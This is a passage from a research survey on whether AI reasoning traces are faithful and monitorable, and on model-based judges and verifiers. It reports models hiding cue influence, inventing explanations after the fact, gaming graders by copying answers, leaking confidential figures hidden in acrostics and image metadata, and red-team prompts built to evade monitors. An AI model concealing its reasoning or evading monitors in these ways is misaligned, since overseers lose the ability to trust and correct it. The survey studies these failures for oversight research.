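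The evidence that answers came to depend more on the traces is mixed. The traces' measured influence on the answers increased in the programming and customer-support tests but not on three safety benchmarks, even though monitors predicted the answers better on those benchmarks. Anwar and colleagues also used Du and colleagues' method to look for reasoning that changed the chance of the final answer. On ethical questions with a hint in the prompt, the share of traces containing such reasoning rose from 24% to 32%, which is within the margin of error. The model chose the hinted answer about as often as before.

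A model could try to earn the reward by copying its answer into the trace. In the earlier study, when the prompt told a larger model that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. Only about 1% of traces showed a deliberate attempt to game the grader. In the follow-up, deleting the copied answers hardly changed the monitorability scores, so copying doesn't explain the gains. The researchers haven't yet established whether the gains hold up under further training or against a model that tries to evade monitoring.

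The reward also has the same limitation as answering from the trace alone. It compares an output's probability under different traces, so it measures whether the written text affects the output, but not why the model wrote that text.

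## Testing whether the steps produced the answer

A reasoning trace can pass a step checker even if it played no part in producing the answer. Researchers test for this by planting a cue in the question, changing the written steps, reading the model's internal states, or using problems whose correct steps they already know. These tests are all proxies for faithfulness. According to *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), there is no gold-standard measure when nobody knows how the model really reasoned.

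### Planting a cue in the question

A cue test checks whether a model mentions something that changed its answer:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask them again with a cue that points to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the cued option.
4. Count how many of those traces say that the model relied on the cue.

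The trace is incomplete if it omits a cue that caused the switch. If it includes the cue, it records that influence for that question, but it may omit others.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length. When a cue had influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

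In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, and every cue pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the cued answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the cue in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

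Young scored the same traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The second method counted any trace containing a telltale phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
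| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Scores depend on the scoring rule. When the cue was the professor's opinion, nearly all traces mentioned the professor, but Sonnet 4 classified only about half as presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. The wording of the cue also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in the earlier study, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Scores from different cue tests are therefore hard to compare.

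The trace was also much more informative than the reply the user sees. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the cue, but only 28.6% of final replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces and none of the final replies acknowledged it.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the cue. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) checks how often this happens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 science questions twice, with no cue either time. It got 52 wrong on the first attempt and 16 of those right on the second. If the second attempt had included a cue to the right answer, a simple cue test would have counted all 16 as answers that the cue had changed.

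Suppose someone runs that test on the 52 questions. With the clue, the model gets 40 right, and 15 of those 40 traces mention the clue. (The 40 and the 15 are invented.) The uncorrected acknowledgement rate is 15/40, or 37.5%, which looks bad.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a correction from epidemiology that OpenAI's monitorability tests also use. If *p*₁ is the chance of the cued answer with the cue and *p*₀ the chance without it, the cue must have influenced at least this share of the cued answers:

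*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Here *R* = (40/52 − 16/52) / (40/52) = 0.6, so the clue influenced at least 24 of the 40 answers. Dividing the uncorrected rate by *R* gives 0.375/0.6, or 62.5%.

That is the most favourable reading. The clue may also have influenced some of the 16 answers that the model could have got right without it. If it influenced all 40 answers, the true rate is 37.5%. In either case, the model relied on the clue without mentioning it in at least nine answers, though the test can't identify which ones. If 24 or more traces had mentioned the clue, the test would not have detected any fault.

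With only 52 questions, chance could change these counts by several answers. Bürger and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 traces for each version of a question and used about 5,000 hours of computing on high-end chips for their experiments.

Young counted all 10,276 switches to the cued answer as effects of the cue. Some were probably unrelated to it, although a model is less likely to land on a particular wrong answer by chance than on the right one. METR avoided most of this problem by using maths questions with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and dropping any question that the model solved in ten attempts without being given a clue.

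### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that cue tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace compresses a large computation into a few paragraphs, so it always leaves things out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed a cue test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving the models more computation when they answered also made them mention the cue more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

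The distinction is sound, but it doesn't help someone who needs the record to be complete. A reviewer who wants to know whether a user's "I doubt it" swayed the answer needs the trace to mention it, even if the rest is accurate.

Cue tests also cover only the influences that the tester thinks of. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones. Cue tests give no result when a model ignores the cue. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues it was given more than 85% of the time unless the prompt pushed it to use them.

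### Changing the written steps

Another test changes the trace but not the question. The tester cuts the trace short, alters a step or inserts a new one, then has the model answer from the changed trace. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same method to compare split and unsplit questions.

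The tester also has to rerun the model from the unedited trace to see how often the answer changes by chance. If the edit changes the answer more often than that, the answer depended on the step. If it doesn't, the model may never have used the step, it may have noticed the error and corrected it, or the same information may appear elsewhere in the trace. Making the model answer immediately after the edit prevents it from writing a correction.

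*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested insertions with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the list of scientists. The researchers started the model's trace with a sentence saying it should omit that item. One version gave a hostile reason (Einstein is a human, and "I hate human"), and the other gave a plausible one (political propaganda has misused his name). When the model complied, the researchers asked it why the item was missing.

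| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that include the item, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| After the hostile reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| After the plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies that disclose the hostile reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies that disclose the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The text of a trace can change an answer. But the inserted sentence was close to a command, and a model that follows a command inserted in its trace may still not rely on its own inferences there.

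The replies show the risk of asking a model to explain itself afterwards. In this experiment the trace contained the real reason for the omission, but the model usually invented a different one when asked later, such as that the list favoured a diversity of fields.

### Reading when the answer was settled

If a model has settled on its answer before it starts writing, the steps can't be how it got there. Researchers can look for this by comparing the model's internal states with its trace as it grows:

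1. Stop the trace after each step.
2. Estimate which answer the model would give at that point, either from its internal states or by making it answer immediately.
3. Work out which answer, if any, the text has reached so far.
4. Compare the two over the whole trace.

*Reasoning Theater* did this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond consists of hard graduate-level science. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it had reached, or said that it hadn't reached one. The researchers then compared how quickly the probe and the reader became accurate as the trace went on. A gap of zero means that they improved at the same rate:

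| | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, while the reader needed to see more of the text first. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 was over 90% confident before it wrote anything. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

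On a question about Python, by contrast, the model initially favored an answer that would have been right in Python 2. Partway through the trace it identified the version as Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed at around that point. In general, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered about half as often per step when it was confident throughout, so passages where it did so are some evidence of real uncertainty, but they didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

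In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. At each step, they converted the model's internal state into a prediction, then checked whether it gave the correct answer a probability above 30% and whether the trace had stated that answer yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% came after the internal prediction had stopped changing, while the model was still writing.

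Edits to the trace suggest that much of this later text contributes little to the answer. Replacing it left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing nearby or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step.

But the 61.9% figure is easy to misread, because a trace counted as having reached the answer only once it stated it, and a model that works through a problem honestly will often lean towards the answer a few steps earlier. If a model settles early, the later text wasn't needed to choose the answer, but it may still have served as a check.

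The two studies seem to disagree about hard tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, traces tracked the model's internal answer more closely on harder questions. Li and colleagues found the lowest agreement on tasks where writing a trace improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42. That correlation depends heavily on one planning benchmark and wasn't significant when they compared ranks instead of raw values. On GPQA-Diamond, which both studies used, Li and colleagues found agreement on 70% to 81% of steps, well above their overall average.

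Knowing exactly when the answer formed would still not show what it was based on. The internal answer and the text can develop together while both depend on something that doesn't appear in the text. Repeated completion, which Du and colleagues used to measure a step's importance, can also show when an answer became likely, and it doesn't require access to internal states, but it has the same limit.

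### Problems whose correct working is known

It is hard to be certain whether a reasoning trace in ordinary language is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems for which the exact quantities needed for each step are known. Software can therefore check every step and count the correct answers that have invalid traces.

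One problem gives these facts, with all arithmetic modulo 23:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, or 21.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, so also 21.

How many organs does the marsh have? Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

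Suppose a trace adds the 21 manatees, instead of the 21 salivary glands, to the 18 ilea. The arithmetic is correct and the answer is still 14, but the step counts animals as organs. The software rejects the step because it compares the quantities that went into each step, not just their values.

The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on valid traces for problems that needed up to 15 operations. They then tested them on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length:

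| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

Of the 750 invalid traces, 384 had no errors in form or arithmetic. A reader would have had to compare them with the problem to find the fault.

An invalid trace can still be faithful if the model actually added the manatees and reached 14 by luck. Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure faithfulness. Their test shows that a correct answer is poor evidence of a valid trace when problems are harder than those in training.

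The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. When the opening sentences were scrambled, affecting about a fifth of the tokens, the model scored 60.1% on the longest problems even though none of its traces was valid. This was about the same as the 58.0% for a model trained on clean traces. With more scrambling, the model still got 74.9% of the 15-operation problems right, compared with 24.7% for one that wrote no trace. A trace can therefore greatly improve a model's accuracy even when part of it is unreadable.

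Another model learned to write traces from unrelated problems. On problems of the lengths used in training, it got 81.7% right, while the model with no trace got 87.6%. Most of these problems were short enough to solve without writing anything.

The same problems show how an inspector could misread a tidy trace as evidence of planning. Models trained on clean traces almost never compute quantities they don't need, but their training questions were always about the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity instead, the share of padded traces among correct answers to 20-operation problems rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question.

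### When the model can't do without its trace

The main reply to this evidence, made by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025, is that most of it comes from tasks a model can do without a trace. On such tasks, the trace may be a justification added afterwards. When a model can't work out the answer internally, some of the computation has to pass through the text, where a reader can see it.

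In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) used 11 models from six families to repeat an experiment comparing cues that gave an answer directly with cues that the model had to decode. One of the harder cues says that the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for a number, starting with A = 0 and B = 1. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is C.

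With simple cues, every model chose the cued answer without saying why more often than it would have chosen that answer anyway. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With cues that needed decoding, the largest increase was 5 points. When models followed one of these cues, they wrote out the decoding.

This doesn't show that the models were unable to hide the decoding. They mostly didn't follow the harder cues, and Dhoot notes that they may have been unable to decode them or just less inclined to use them. In a second experiment with more kinds of cue, models concealed their use of a cue less than 30% of the time, even when they could decode it without writing out the steps. They didn't need to be open about the cue in those cases, so training could remove that openness.

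METR collected stronger evidence by making sure the models used the clues. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers and instructions to use them. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't work out the clue without writing out its reasoning. In only three did the model plausibly neither show its working nor mention the clue, and in those it may have solved the problem itself instead of using the clue.

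The standard for passing was lower than in most cue tests, because a trace could either mention the clue or show each major step in working it out. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a trace would pass if the model wrote that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then added 7 to get 23. That trace shows the calculation but gives a false source for it. Models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, even when the clues were complex.

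METR argues that an unfaithful trace matters less if a reader can still tell that something is wrong. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Experts spent 119 hours writing prompts to prevent this detection, including one that told the model producing the trace to shout "Eureka!" and state its answer. These prompts made traces less faithful on easy clues but not on hard ones, and the resulting traces were odd enough to reveal that a clue had been used. However, the clues and prompts were artificial, and METR didn't train any model to hide its reasoning.

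### Influences that stay out of a necessary trace

Bürger and colleagues found failures even when the model needed its trace. In their clearest case, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid disease diagnoses based on 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. To rule out justifications added afterwards, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without a trace.

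The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. These facts almost never appeared as reasons in the traces.

The researchers tested whether the model did the hard part of the reasoning in writing and silently took the patient's sex into account only at the end. They took traces written without the fact and added it to the question just as the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have come through the reasoning, perhaps by shifting many small choices along the way. The exact mechanism is unknown.

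So it matters what the model needs the trace for:

| What the model needs its trace for | Example | Does the trace show the influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A cue that states the answer | Often not |
| The answer, though it could take the factor into account separately | Converting laboratory values in writing, then allowing for the patient's age in one pass | Not reliably |
| Taking the factor into account, but only as a slight bias on other reasoning | The patient's sex in the thyroid task | Almost never in that task |
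| A long run of passes devoted mainly to the factor | Decoding an arithmetic cue | Nearly always so far |

Bürger and colleagues offer the last row as a hypothesis. Their own tests used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

The argument from necessity therefore applies much better to deliberate, complicated behaviour than to simple bias. METR says that traces may not reveal whether a model took a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, told a user what they wanted to hear, or behaved slightly differently during a test. The placebo question has the same weakness because it is easy.

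The protection also depends on the model. Most of the models in Dhoot's study needed a trace to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A model that needs its trace could still write it in a form that nobody else can read, and none of these experiments tested for that.

### Testing split questions

METR suggests making bad behaviour harder to carry out silently, for example by questioning two copies of a model separately so that they would have to coordinate a lie. Splitting a question into separate runs has a similar effect and also lets a tester find where an influence enters.

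A cue test of the placebo program would add "I doubt it" to the user's question and compare the selected passages, the verdicts and the conclusion with those from runs without the remark. The tester should first run the program twice without the remark to see how much the selection varies anyway. A larger change when the remark is added would indicate that it influenced the selection. The verdict on any given passage shouldn't change beyond ordinary variation, because the remark isn't in the judging run's input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured how much a user's suggestion reduced accuracy, but that doesn't show whether the suggestion had its effect through the sub-questions or the final step.

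Editing is easier when the question is split, because the tester can replace one sub-answer and rerun only the steps that use it. The tester can work out the effect without running a model if a fixed rule combines the sub-answers, but the test is essential if a model combines them. Published results differ widely. Creswell and Shanahan's system lost nearly all its accuracy when the wrong facts were swapped in, but most answers in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' study did not change when one sub-answer contained a mistake.

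A timing test could check for slanted sub-questions. The tester would read the model's internal states as it writes the sub-questions, to see whether the final answer is already fixed. If it is, the model may be choosing sub-questions to fit that answer. Neither *Reasoning Theater* nor Li and colleagues ran this test, since both studied continuous traces.

### Testing code and formal logic

When an interpreter computes the answer by running a program the model wrote, the result of an editing test is largely predictable. A cue test is more useful because it can show what influenced the model as it wrote the program.

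A program gives a model little room to mention that a cue influenced it, so the tester should compare the programs the model writes with and without the cue. If adding "I doubt it" changes `used_placebo = True` to `used_placebo = False`, the cue has influenced the answer through a line that the interpreter executes faithfully. The same comparison works for premises that a model translates into logic. None of the cue studies above tested models that write their reasoning as code or logic.

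LogicTrack also needs an editing test, because the model itself states the final answer after the solver has checked the steps. A tester could replace a verified conclusion with its opposite, have the model answer immediately, and see whether the answer changes to match. Hu and colleagues' figures for correct answers and verified steps don't measure whether the answer depends on those steps.

A timing test would examine the model's internal states just before it writes the first line of code or the first premise. If the answer is already settled at that point, the program may only justify it. The timing studies above didn't test this either. For mathematics, a tester could start with iGSM, where software already identifies which quantities the program should use.

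## Checking only the finished output with a second model

After-the-fact verification uses a second model to judge the finished output, so it works even when the developer can't see the first model's trace. It also needs only one check per answer instead of dozens.

### Forms of the check

Suppose a model has answered "Yes" to the placebo question and added a short explanation. A second model can check this in several ways:

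- **A judge** reads the question and the answer and returns a score or verdict. Some judges compare two answers and pick the better one.
- **A critic** lists faults, such as a quotation that isn't in the paper, and leaves the decision to a person or another model.
- **A reasoning verifier** works through the answer in writing before it gives a verdict.
- **An independent solver** answers the question without seeing the first answer, and software compares the two.

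*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of hardware designs and found that many wrong rejections disappeared when the models reasoned before giving a verdict instead of after. A model writes its tokens in order, so reasoning written after a verdict can only justify it.

An independent solver can't be misled by the first model's argument, but the answers have to be easy to compare, as with voting. One compromise is for the checker to write questions about the answer, answer them separately, and judge the original against the results. When models checked their own answers this way in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), their recall rose from 55% to 59%, and their specificity, the other measure of accuracy, did not fall.

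In 2024 OpenAI trained a critic model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Human trainers preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's own in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs, partly because it made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems. OpenAI could make CriticGPT look harder for problems, but it then invented more of them.

The same year, Kirchner and colleagues trained models in a prover-verifier game on grade-school maths. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions, a "sneaky" one for flawed solutions, and a verifier learned to tell them apart. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, report that this made solutions easier to check but modestly less accurate than training for correctness alone. A solution written to be easy to check may still leave out how the model found the answer.

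### How often the verdict is right

The best current judges are very accurate when there is a correct answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on several benchmarks. JudgeBench asks which of two answers is objectively correct, and MT-Bench asks which one human experts preferred. These are the results for five of the models:

| Judge | JudgeBench: agreement | JudgeBench: κ | MT-Bench: agreement | MT-Bench: κ |
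|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.84 | 84.9% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 84.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 83.6% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.31 | 83.2% | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 0.29 | 81.0% | 0.41 |

Cohen's kappa, or κ, corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, so a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, every judge's κ was at least 33 points below its raw agreement. Some of that gap may come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. Scores for a 2024 model and a 2026 model barely differ on MT-Bench but differ clearly on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench by κ and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge's score on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its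 score on another.

Repeating the same judgement doesn't reveal a judge's biases. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were highly consistent when they repeated a judgement, but when Norman and colleagues showed them each pair of answers in both orders, they chose the answer in one position about 63% and 69% of the time, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. A preference for longer answers, a known fault of earlier judges, was negligible in all 21 models.

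Model judges can also match professionals. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three models graded 341 points in answers to legal questions. Individual attorneys agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict 83.4% of the time (κ = 0.64), and the models' κ ranged from 0.71 to 0.73. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of the points and wrongly failed 7.0%.

Errors tend to concentrate in unclear cases. The model judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) were 96% to 97% accurate overall but only about 60% to 70% accurate on items classed as ambiguous. With the simplest prompt, 359 of the judges' 406 errors were on those items. Longer prompts with examples improved accuracy on ambiguous items but reduced it on items where people had nearly agreed.

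A checker's main weakness depends on the field. In mathematics, it is accepting bad proofs, and *AdvancedMathBench* reports that several models did this often. In code and hardware, it is rejecting good work. The reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more detailed instructions can lead a model to find even more faults that don't exist.

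The same pattern appears when a model writes a program to do the checking. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 62.1. On tasks where the agent had to leave a system in a certain state, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted only 23% of valid solutions. They let no attempted cheats through, so they would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of bad outputs.

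Despite these difficulties, smaller models are fairly close to the best ones at checking proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones, but up to about 25% less consistent from one attempt to the next. With better prompting, Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What a verdict establishes

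An accurate check is good evidence that an output is right or acceptable, which is enough for many purposes. But as in the placebo example, it gives little information about how the first model produced that output.

The second model's verdict may be correct without resting on the output's real merits or faults. Some correct verdicts in *RTLReviewBench* depended on false claims about the design. Recchia and colleagues point out that research on AI oversight has mostly measured whether a judge rejects flawed answers, not whether it finds the actual flaw. A judge that rejects a flawed proof because of a flaw that isn't there is scored as correct on such a test, but there is less reason to expect it to be right about the next proof.

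A judge model's verdict sometimes depends on things that have nothing to do with the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes an experiment that tried to fool judges with single symbols or stock opening phrases. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are old models, but according to the review, larger judges aren't reliably safer.

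With this design, the developer doesn't know the reasons behind either model's output. The developer can inspect the second model's reasoning with any of the methods described so far, but that means checking it step by step.

### Guessing the cause from outside

How well can a second model guess what the first one did, and why? OpenAI studied this in December 2025 with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each one, a model did a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about it. The evaluations were of three types:

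| Type | Set-up | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The researchers change something, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change affected the model's behaviour |
| Process | The task has only a few valid methods, which experts list in advance | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | The output has a property that the researchers can measure reliably, such as code that cheats | Whether the output has that property |

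A monitor that is given only the output should be most likely to succeed on outcome-property evaluations, because these concern what the model did rather than how it reached its answer, which is the subject of intervention and process evaluations.

OpenAI scored the monitors by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The monitor's score is its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches, multiplied by its true negative rate, the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.25. One that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

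In the study, monitors saw only the trace, only the actions and final output, or everything. In almost every setting, monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. More time to reason also helped monitors more when they could read the trace.

Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, but monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Monitorability changed little over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, apart from a rise at the start, but two runs are not much evidence.

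OpenAI also tried asking follow-up questions. After the model had answered, with its original trace still in view, the researchers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new trace as well. This improved the monitor's scores, particularly for models that had reasoned only briefly, and asking repeatedly improved them further. Scores improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, without the new trace, so the models apparently disclosed more in their traces than in their replies.

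The study also produced the earlier finding that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one while being easier to monitor. OpenAI tested this on a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of about 100. Choosing the smaller model means the developer pays for more computing when the model runs and may lose a little capability, and users may wait longer. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once and measured capability only on maths, science and coding, so the size of the tax elsewhere is uncertain.

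One of the study's results came from a statistical error. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the intervention tests ran each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without, and kept every problem where the change seemed to have an effect. Many of those effects were noise, so the monitor lost points for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist. This produced an apparent drop in monitorability late in training on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The corrected method uses 18 runs of each kind to decide whether a problem counts and the other 12 to score it. After the correction, too few valid problems remained late in training to report a score.

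OpenAI reran the suite in September 2026 for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra was harder to monitor from its trace than GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths, mainly because its traces were shorter and often lacked the evidence a monitor needed. Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from actions and outputs alone, but monitors that could read the trace still did much better.

Astra's higher score on actions had mixed causes. In a test about patients' opinions, its final answers more often cited the opinion that had influenced them, while its traces tended to leave that opinion out and give independent-looking reasons. In another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures badly, and OpenAI saw no sign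 that Astra was trying less hard to hide them.

Guan and colleagues defend measuring monitorability instead of faithfulness. If a model doing long multiplication doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4, its trace is incomplete, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow the calculation. Monitorability is a reasonable measure if the goal is to catch misbehaviour. It is less useful to someone who wants to know the basis of an answer, because a high score means that the monitor's inferences are usually correct, and these may be based on how such models generally behave.

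### Shared blind spots

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each miss 20% of wrong answers, only 4% get past both when their errors are independent, but 20% do when both miss the same answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). Their measure therefore has the same form as κ:

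similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. Nine judges then decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of this was because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

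In one case, a judge model scored a smaller model from its own family above a more accurate one. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama's.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with a different measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Accurate models agreed more often in these cases, as did models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

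Adding more judges therefore helps less than it might seem. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges together are equivalent to about two independent votes. This corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.44 under the usual formula for the effective number of votes among *n* equally correlated votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Even a different kind of judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" from other vendors. The two kinds tended to err on the same items, and combining them gave only small gains. Some of these apparent errors may reflect problems with the human grades, since the judges could be agreeing on items where the official grade follows an unstated convention or where the human graders disagreed.

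Using a checker from a different model family helps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models check answers to nine sets of problems. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share that were correct before checking. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked another model from its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the first model's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

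Stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, possibly because they already check it while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Some differences between checkers have causes other than a shared blind spot. In the Hard2Verify tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 was also worst on Gemini's solutions. Gemini's poor result on its own work may therefore reflect errors that were harder to spot rather than favouritism.

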